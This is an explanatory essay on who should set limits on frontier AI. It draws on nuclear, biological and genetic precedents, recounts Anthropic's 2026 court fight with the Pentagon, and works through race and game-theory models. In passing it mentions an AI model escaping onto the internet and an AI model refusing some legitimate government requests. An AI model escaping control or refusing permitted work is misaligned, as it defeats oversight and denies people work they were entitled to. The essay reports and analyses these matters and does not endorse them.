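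Until recently, hardly anyone had much to gain by breaking this norm. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disorder to every embryo. The market would be far larger if companies could offer parents taller or cleverer children, and some of the technology's supporters say openly that they want this.

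### The Biological Weapons Convention

Germ warfare has long disgusted people. Chas Bartolome (2022) notes in *Biopreparat* that major powers gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Governments then turned this norm into law by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or transfer such weapons.

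The convention has no inspectors. Member states share information voluntarily and raise any suspicions with one another (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg testified in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

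Foreign governments learned most of the details from people who had worked at Biopreparat. CISSM (2019) names Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes and left in October 1989, as the first major defector. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. According to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, Russian officials admitted that year that the banned work had continued until March, when the president ordered it to end. The Soviet Union and then Russia had been violating the treaty for 17 years.

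Even the defectors left a lot unexplained, because Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the most important decisions. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a 900-page study could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

Russia now says it has no such programme, and the convention still gives other countries no formal way to check. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one verification proposal because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information.

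### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The same work argues that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

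That treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that civilian nuclear material isn't going into bombs. If they find a violation, the IAEA cannot punish the country itself, but its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action.

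Iran began investing secretly in its nuclear programme in the late 1990s. An Iranian opposition group exposed the work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. Years of sanctions and negotiation led to a deal in 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on the programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. As American sanctions tightened, Iran complied with less and less of the deal.

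India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The treaty is also under strain among the countries that support it. In May 2026, for the third review conference in a row, its members failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, and criticises the five nuclear powers for refusing to compromise. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks governments still praise the treaty but do too little to carry it out.

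Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason. The other reasons may be the cost of a bomb, the protection that American allies already had, and a widespread feeling that nuclear weapons are abhorrent.

### What the norms and laws achieved

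| | Recombinant DNA | Embryo editing | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the limit | Leading biologists | Scientists, then governments | Governments, after some had disarmed alone | Governments |
| Moral or legal | Moral, later a condition of funding | Moral, with weak rules that China later strengthened | Legal, with a strong norm behind it | Legal, with inspections |
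| What it forbade | Two kinds of experiment, for a time | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Developing, making or transferring the weapons | Acquiring the bomb, for most members |
| Who broke it | Nobody, as far as is known | He Jiankui and colleagues | The Soviet Union, then Russia | Iran, among others |
| What followed | Work resumed under guidelines | Prison, fines and a new crime | An admission in 1992, but still no inspections | Sanctions and a deal that broke down |

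Moral norms have restrained people while officials were still working out what to do. The recombinant DNA moratorium began as soon as biologists read Berg's letter and agreed with it. The NIH guidelines took two more years, and Congress never passed a law. Scientists also declared pregnancies with gene-edited embryos irresponsible more than five years before China made them a specific crime.

Norms can also affect work that no inspector sees. Berg gave up an experiment in his own laboratory that nobody had forbidden. Someone in a secret programme who thinks the work is wrong may tell outsiders about it, as the Soviet defectors did, although they may have had other motives too. But many of their colleagues kept quiet for years, so conscience does not reliably expose secret programmes.

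A norm is also harder to keep when people fear a rival. Time's *Doomsday* compares Berg's appeal to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. According to a study that Hatz reviews, these efforts had limited or ambiguous success. Some of those physicists later helped build the bomb.

He Jiankui knew that other scientists would condemn his experiment but went ahead. A court could imprison him whether or not he accepted the norm, but it acted only after three children had been born with altered genes, which may pass to later generations. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* argues that the threat of prosecution may work, but that there should also be less extreme ways to keep researchers in line. Checks that prevent harm matter even more for a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first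 time someone breaks the rules, because no court could repair the damage.

Treaties are harder to enforce than national laws. A country can refuse to join or can leave, and no police force can arrest a government. A treaty therefore depends on its members being able to detect violations and willing to act against them. The biological weapons treaty gave members little help in detecting violations, and the Soviet programme ran for 14 years under it before the first major defector left.

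Inspections help, but they don't guarantee that anyone will notice a violation or stop it. Iran's opponents exposed its secret nuclear programme before the inspectors did. The inspectors were most useful after that, because they could establish whether the accusation was true and give other governments grounds for sanctions. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the convention lets inspectors visit any member state.

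Norms and laws also strengthened each other. China attached criminal penalties to a practice its ethics guidelines had prohibited since 2003, and governments found it easier to ban biological weapons after some had given them up. It is hard to tell from four cases how much norms or laws would have achieved alone.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Companies stand to make far more money from AI than anyone expected from recombinant DNA in 1974. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the new methods had no practical applications yet, so scientists mostly lost time and the chance to publish first because of the moratorium. A year later Herbert Boyer, one of the original letter's 11 signatories, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, and a moratorium might have been much harder to arrange by then. Frontier AI companies already have customers and investors and are spending enormous sums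 on data centres, so they more closely resemble the embryo-editing start-ups, though they have far more at stake.

Berg's committee asked scientists to stop certain experiments and stopped its own, whereas those who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing could carry on with their work.

Private firms do most frontier AI development, whereas academic scientists did most of the early work on recombinant DNA and governments built the nuclear and biological weapons. The threat of losing NIH grants helped restrain scientists after Asilomar, but it would not restrain a company that doesn't need them. However, a government can fine an AI company, search its offices or take it to court, whereas the Soviet government was breaking its own promise not to develop biological weapons and could hide the evidence behind state secrecy. There are also only a handful of frontier companies, far fewer than the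 laboratories that had to observe the 1974 moratorium. This kind of enforcement fails if a government decides to build dangerous AI itself or to protect a company that does.

Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Fuel for a typical power station contains about 3 to 5% uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. No comparable measurement distinguishes a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair from one that finds them for an attacker, and the same model can do both. Biology is a closer comparison, because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and Biopreparat used civilian work as cover. The biological weapons treaty is also the one that governments left without inspections, partly to protect commercial secrets,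 and AI companies have valuable secrets too.

However, frontier AI depends on scarce chips that inspectors could count. Several of the works that Hatz reviews compare chips to the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb, because all are physical goods that few suppliers can make. One work argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear checks governments have already carried out, if inspectors concentrate on chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

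The comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. They also have many harmless uses, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given capability. A thief can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with uranium. Counting chips could therefore help inspectors identify who can train a frontier model, but they would learn much less about who already has a copy of one.

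AI also changes faster than these institutions did. The NIH took two years to replace the moratorium with guidelines. At the pace METR most recently estimated, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima. A norm or an emergency power could restrain developers sooner, but a treaty on AI would need a way to update its limits without renegotiating the whole treaty.

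Hiroshima also left no doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do, while governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed politicians but killed nobody. Berg and his colleagues acted before any disaster, in response to a danger they admitted they hadn't demonstrated. But they only had to convince other biologists, who understood the experiments and could stop doing them without anyone's permission.

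## Who should set the limits

The biologists who signed Berg's letter could stop their own experiments, but people living near the laboratories also had a stake in when the work resumed. Three months after Asilomar, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists there had been "making public policy" in private. Critics now make the same complaint about AI companies and, in some cases, about governments.

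### Five tests for a rule-setter

1. **Consent:** Have the people exposed to the risk agreed, directly or through representatives, to let this body decide?
2. **Knowledge:** Does it understand the technology well enough to tell a dangerous step from a safe one?
3. **Freedom from conflicting interests:** Can it choose a strict limit or a loose one without gaining or losing much itself?
4. **Accountability:** If it makes a bad mistake, can the people it harmed remove it, overrule it or make it pay?
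5. **Power to enforce:** Can it make unwilling developers comply?

Someone who limits only their own conduct hardly needs to pass these tests. An engineer, for example, does not have to ask the public before refusing to work on a weapon. A body that makes rules for everyone needs much more authority, and so does a company that decides to go ahead with dangerous work, because other people bear the risk.

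### How the candidates compare

AI companies know the most about their own models and have complete control over whether to train them. But while their customers accept terms of service, nobody else has agreed to anything, and a company that sets a strict limit may lose money to a rival that doesn't.

Expert bodies can learn much of what AI companies know if the companies give them access. Some, such as Britain's AISI, belong to a government, while others, such as METR, are private. Their independence depends on who pays them and where their staff hope to work next. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to say how much risk is worth taking.

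Elected legislatures are the obvious bodies to set the limits, since voters choose their members and can vote them out. They can hire the expertise they lack. But legislators need money for campaigns, and AI companies and investors have plenty of it. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stricter regulation.

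A president can act faster than a legislature and sees secret intelligence. But the president also commands an army that wants to use AI, so the executive branch would be regulating a technology it also buys.

Everyone in the world is exposed to the gravest risks from AI, so an international body has the best claim to represent them. The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence, but they can't prescribe policy, and their remit excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel could give governments a shared account of the danger, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change, but it can't stop anyone from training a model.

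| | Consent | Knowledge | Conflicting interests | Accountability | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | From customers only | High | Severe | To boards and shareholders, and sometimes to courts | Over their own models |
| Expert bodies | Only if elected officials appoint them | High, given access | Depend on funding and careers | Weak | None, unless a law grants it |
| Congress | From American voters | Low, but it can hire experts | Campaign money | Elections | Strong at home |
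| President and agencies | From American voters | Uneven, with secret intelligence | Also a buyer of AI | Elections and courts | Strong and fast |
| US states | From one state's voters | Usually lower | Local jobs and taxes | Elections and courts | Fines and lawsuits |
| International institutions | From governments, some of them unelected | High on the UN panel | National rivalries | Weak | Depends on members |
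| The public, voting directly | The most direct | Very uneven | Differ from person to person | Nobody to dismiss | Only where a vote makes law |

No candidate meets every criterion, which is a reason to divide the work. Experts could measure the risk, a legislature could decide how much is acceptable, and an agency could enforce that limit. Most of the bills before Congress are based on some division of this kind.

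### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies sometimes want stricter limits than governments do, although the table might suggest otherwise. In February 2026, the month in which it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic was fighting to keep two limits that the US government wanted it to remove. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

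American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to give up those two bans.

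In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Dario Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two refusals. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) His objection to surveillance was mainly moral. The government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thinks this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

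He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved, mainly on technical grounds. He accepted that countries might one day need them but said today's models were too unreliable. By his account, Anthropic offered to help improve them and the Pentagon didn't accept.

On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei about three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said it had never applied to an American company. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat his company as a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential. He replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

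On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence.

### The argument that elected government must decide

Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In his view, Congress writes the rules, and no company should add its own. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in an institute statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

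The practical worry behind this is that if every supplier kept its own list of unacceptable uses, commanders might discover during a war what their software wouldn't do. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, Anthropic was asking for something closer to a say in operations than its public statements suggested.

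Thayer's complaint about embedding fits the facts less well. Both limits were in place from the start, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted a new contract, so Anthropic had not made itself indispensable and then changed its terms.

### The argument that a firm may refuse

A company that declines to sell something hasn't stopped the government from getting it elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. In a later statement, Anthropic said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use.

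A company's refusal therefore amounts to a veto mainly when no one else can do the work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models. A company with the only model capable of defending the country would have a much weaker claim to refuse, because its decision would bind everyone.

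The democratic argument also assumes that the people's representatives have decided. Where Congress has passed no law, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the model. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) objected to both sides for this reason, a week before the designation. It described the threat against Anthropic as extreme, but argued that the deeper problem was setting military rules through ad hoc haggling.

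On surveillance, the Pentagon was asking to judge its own powers, while Anthropic was giving up a contract worth up to $200 million. The company therefore had the less obvious conflict of interest, though its stand may have won it customers and recruits. But one company's refusal protects Americans from surveillance only until another company agrees, so a lasting limit requires a law.

### How the courts have ruled

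Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government had claimed that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during military operations, but later backed away from this because Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

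Lin found other signs that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but said it couldn't punish Anthropic for its views.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear has some basis, because a company can train its next model to refuse a task, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Anthropic worked to fix that problem, and the Pentagon tests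 each new model before using it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin reports that Henderson read the statute as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep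 removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

A win for Anthropic wouldn't settle how the military may use AI, since the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. The executive has also been tightening its terms for suppliers. In June, a presidential memo required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. European companies couldn't rely on regulation to limit military use either, because the EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

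### Whether federal law should override state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Where it hasn't acted, states can usually make their own rules, as California and New York have done for frontier AI. Several attempts to stop states from regulating AI have failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal state laws by executive order.

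In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of the leading companies twice a year, and that it faces opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have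 overridden state AI laws, but those talks stalled.

Supporters of a single federal rule have a good argument based on consent. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a strict California rule about training affects people in Texas who never voted for it. Complying with fifty different state rules would also cost companies money without necessarily making anyone safer. And states can't see the classified intelligence that might reveal a threat.

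The consent argument counts against a federal law that blocks state rules without replacing them, because such a law leaves the decision to AI companies, which no voters have chosen. Three years is also a long time in AI development, so lawmakers can't assume that federal duties drafted in 2026 will still suit the models of 2029.

Congress could take a middle course between leaving AI rules entirely to the states and barring states from making them. It could set a minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. Or it could override a state law only where a federal duty covers the same risk at least as strictly. Companies would still face some differences between states, but nobody would lose a state protection before a federal one replaced it.

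### Subsidiarity

Under the principle of subsidiarity, decisions belong at the lowest level able to handle them. Pope Pius XI set it out in 1931, in the same tradition of Catholic teaching as Leo XIV's encyclical. It is also part of the European Union's founding treaties. In areas where the Union doesn't have exclusive powers, it may act only when member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves.

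Subsidiarity, often cited in favour of local control, also requires passing a decision upwards when a lower level can't handle it. A hospital can decide whether its doctors may use a model to draft notes. A town can decide whether it has enough water for a data centre, and a state can regulate how landlords or employers use AI. None of them can contain a model that escapes onto the internet, so rules about training frontier models belong at least at the national level. A single country can't handle a risk that any of several countries might create, so some decisions have to be made internationally. The wording of the Obernolte and Trahan draft partly follows this division, since it singles out state laws on developing AI.

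The early history of recombinant DNA research shows that even a city government can set limits on a new technology. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt of several months. The council set up a review board of local residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business. After months of listening to scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the work with safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the city made them law in 1977.

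The residents did well on consent, had little to gain either way, and learned enough to ask for sensible changes. But the danger they considered was mostly local. A city that halted AI training within its borders would probably just move the work to another city.

Subsidiarity also explains why companies should set some of their own limits. A company is the lowest level at which anyone can decide how to run a particular test, and it can fix a fault in days. But it can't solve the problem of competition with its rivals alone, which is why Anthropic, OpenAI and more than a thousand employees asked for help from a higher level.

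### What polls can justify

Polls offer the quickest way to ask the public directly. Three large American surveys from before the events of 2026 found strong support for regulation:

- In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. By 80% to 9%, people preferred the rules.
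- In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.
- In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Not far enough was the answer of 58%, and of 56% in a separate survey of 1,013 AI experts.

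With samples this large, chance would shift the results by only two or three points. The wording of the questions matters much more. Gallup's question put safety and data security together, so someone who cared only about privacy would have chosen the rules. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence one day with people who never would. Pew asked about regulating the use of AI, which needn't slow its development.

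These surveys are good evidence against the claim that Americans have accepted an AI race. A company that says the public wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible needs to explain why so few people chose that option. The results also give politicians a reason to act, and the worry is harder to dismiss as ignorance because the experts Pew surveyed agreed with the general public.

But a legislator can't learn from a poll whether to require a 14-day wait or a 90-day one. A poll also can't show that AI is dangerous, and respondents who favor slower development haven't had to give anything up for it. The majority may feel less strongly than a minority who are waiting for a cure. These polls surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people exposed to the risk.

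A referendum carries more authority than a poll because it can make law, but it has similar problems with detail. Californians can pass laws by ballot initiative, and their legislature usually can't amend those laws without voters' approval. That would be a poor way to set a compute threshold that better algorithms will soon make obsolete.

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, and the members hear evidence and question experts before they vote. Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair in 2016, partly to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly recommended replacing the ban, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to repeal it. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster cures, since experts have no special authority on that part of the decision. But an assembly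 would be much too slow to respond to an emergency.

### The danger of a body that can halt AI

The fifth test conflicts with the rest, because officials with enough power to halt AI development could also use that power to help friends and punish critics. A government could ban private work on frontier models while its own laboratories continued in secret, and use the results against opponents at home. Such abuse worries people who take the risk from AI seriously as well as people who don't. Carlsmith, who supports building the capacity to restrain AI development, is most concerned that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development.

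This danger is greater with what Carlsmith calls "green-lighting" than with "red-lighting". Red-lighting halts further progress, while green-lighting approves the next step once it is safe enough, so the approving body has to understand the most advanced systems in detail. If several countries run that body together, they may have to share algorithms and other secrets, and it could become the centre of AI development itself. A body that can only halt work needs less information and holds fewer secrets that could be stolen, but it is useful only for a while, because somebody eventually has to decide when work can resume.

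Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence that the fear of abuse is realistic. Congress gave the Pentagon its power over supply-chain risks to protect military systems from sabotage, but Lin found that officials used it to make an example of a critic. The law already had safeguards that required Hegseth to consult procurement officials, explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work, and notify Congress. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its records did not show what less intrusive measures it had considered.

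Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, about four weeks after they began, and ruled against them for good in August. But the other court declined to suspend the parallel designation in April and later upheld it. Legal safeguards depend on judges' willingness to question national security claims, and here the two courts disagreed.

People outside the country have even less protection, because they can't vote against the officials responsible. Constantin reports that when the US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June, Indian developers lost access overnight.

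Lawmakers could build stronger safeguards into any power to stop AI development:

- Officials would have to publish their reasons, apart from details that would help an attacker, and hear the company first unless the danger was immediate.
- An emergency order would expire after a few weeks unless a judge or the legislature renewed it.
- The body that measures a model's capabilities would be separate from the one that decides whether to halt it.
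- The same limits would apply to government and military laboratories.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive should need approval from Congress before deploying advanced AI in the functions it could most easily abuse, much as a president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a judge. This would have forced elected representatives to vote on something like the uses that Anthropic refused. It wouldn't help if the president's party controlled Congress and had no wish to object.

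Each safeguard against wrongful orders to stop AI work also makes justified orders less effective. An expiry date lets a reckless company wait out an order, and a hearing gives it time to finish a training run. The best compromise is probably to let officials stop work quickly for a short time and to make a longer halt much harder to get. A company would then lose only weeks of work to a wrongful order, for which a government could compensate it, and a justified order would give a court or legislature time to look at the evidence.

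## When some governments restrict AI and others do not

A national law can't bind developers abroad, so each government has a reason to consider what other governments will do before it restrains its own companies.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries are developing advanced AI, and each must choose to slow down or race. The prize is worth 100. A country that races alone takes all of it, and if both make the same choice, each gets 50. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each country loses a further L.

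A lone racer has an 80% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of losing L, so its expected payoff is 80 − 0.2L. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 180 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 47.5 − 0.05L | 42.5 | 38.5 | 32.5 |
| It races alone | 80 − 0.2L | 60 | 44 | 20 |
| It slows down while the rival races | −0.2L | −20 | −36 | −60 |
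| Both race | 30 − 0.4L | −10 | −42 | −90 |

If the rival slows down, racing is better when:

80 − 0.2L > 47.5 − 0.05L

This holds if L is below about 217. If the rival races, racing is better when:

30 − 0.4L > −0.2L

This holds if L is below 150.

When L is below 150, then, racing is each country's best choice whatever its rival does. If L is 100, both countries race and each expects −10, although each could have expected 42.5 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios in July 2026 described the position of AI companies and countries.

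Between 150 and about 217, each country prefers to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each country wants to convince its rival that it will never slow down, and if both succeed, they get the worst result.

Above 217, slowing down is best whatever the rival does, so a country should do it alone if necessary.

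### What persuasion, trust and treaties can do

An L of 150 means that a catastrophe is one and a half times as bad as winning the whole prize is good. Most people would give human extinction a much higher L. A government that races anyway may not believe the game's probabilities. If it thinks every risk is a tenth as large as the game assumes, racing is its best choice for any L below 2,400. Campaigners therefore have to convince governments that a catastrophe is both likely enough and bad enough to justify restraint.

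Convincing only one government has mixed results. If L is 300 for one country and 100 for the other, the first slows down and the second races. The risk of catastrophe is 20% instead of 40%, but the country that took the danger less seriously gets the prize.

John Strand, who owns a security company, argues in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. In this game, that belief isn't enough, because with L at 100, a country that trusts its rival to slow down gains 17.5 by racing.

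Trust matters more if each country also fears domination. Suppose a country loses 50 if its rival wins the prize alone. Racing is then the better reply to a racing rival whenever L is below 350, instead of 150. The better reply to a rival that slows down doesn't change, so when L is between 217 and 350, each country wants to do the same as the other. This is a stag hunt, as in Carlsmith's example, and reassurance might be enough to stop the race. Below 217 it wouldn't be enough, because each country would do better by racing even if it knew the other would slow down.

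A treaty can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. When L is 100, the penalty has to be above 17.5 to remove the incentive to race, or above 35 if inspectors catch only half of all violations.

A treaty could also require countries to share the prize. If a lone racer had to hand over half its winnings, it would expect 40 − 0.2L, which is always less than it would get if both slowed down. Slowing down would then be best at any L, even against a rival that raced. But a country that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might refuse to share it.

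Countries may also hold back if they expect to face the same choice again. At L = 100, a country that breaks an agreement gains 17.5 once. If its rival then races forever, it loses 52.5 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off on average as long as the chance of another round is above 25%. This favours slowing down in small steps that each side can match. This reasoning fails if one country expects the next step to decide the race for good.

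### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be, whereas safety is all or nothing in the two-country game. A team with capability c picks a safety level s between 0 and 1 and scores c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

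Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and with n equally placed teams the chance of that is 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ/(en)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

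If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second most capable team divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 if enmity is half as strong.

With μ at 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

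| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, a race is safer when there are fewer rivals and they are less hostile, and safest when no team has any information. But the teams can learn only about one another's capabilities. They can't make an agreement or check whether a rival is keeping it, so the result may not count against openness between countries. Information can also make a leader more careful if it shows that the leader is far ahead.

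In the model, a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat should expect teams to take more care than the model predicts. The two-country game also predicts more care when L is large. Judging by both models, fear of the rival causes much of the damage.

In the race model, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. When an American company leads, the second-place team is usually another American company. A US law could slow both at once, which would make China the main rival.

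### How far behind China is

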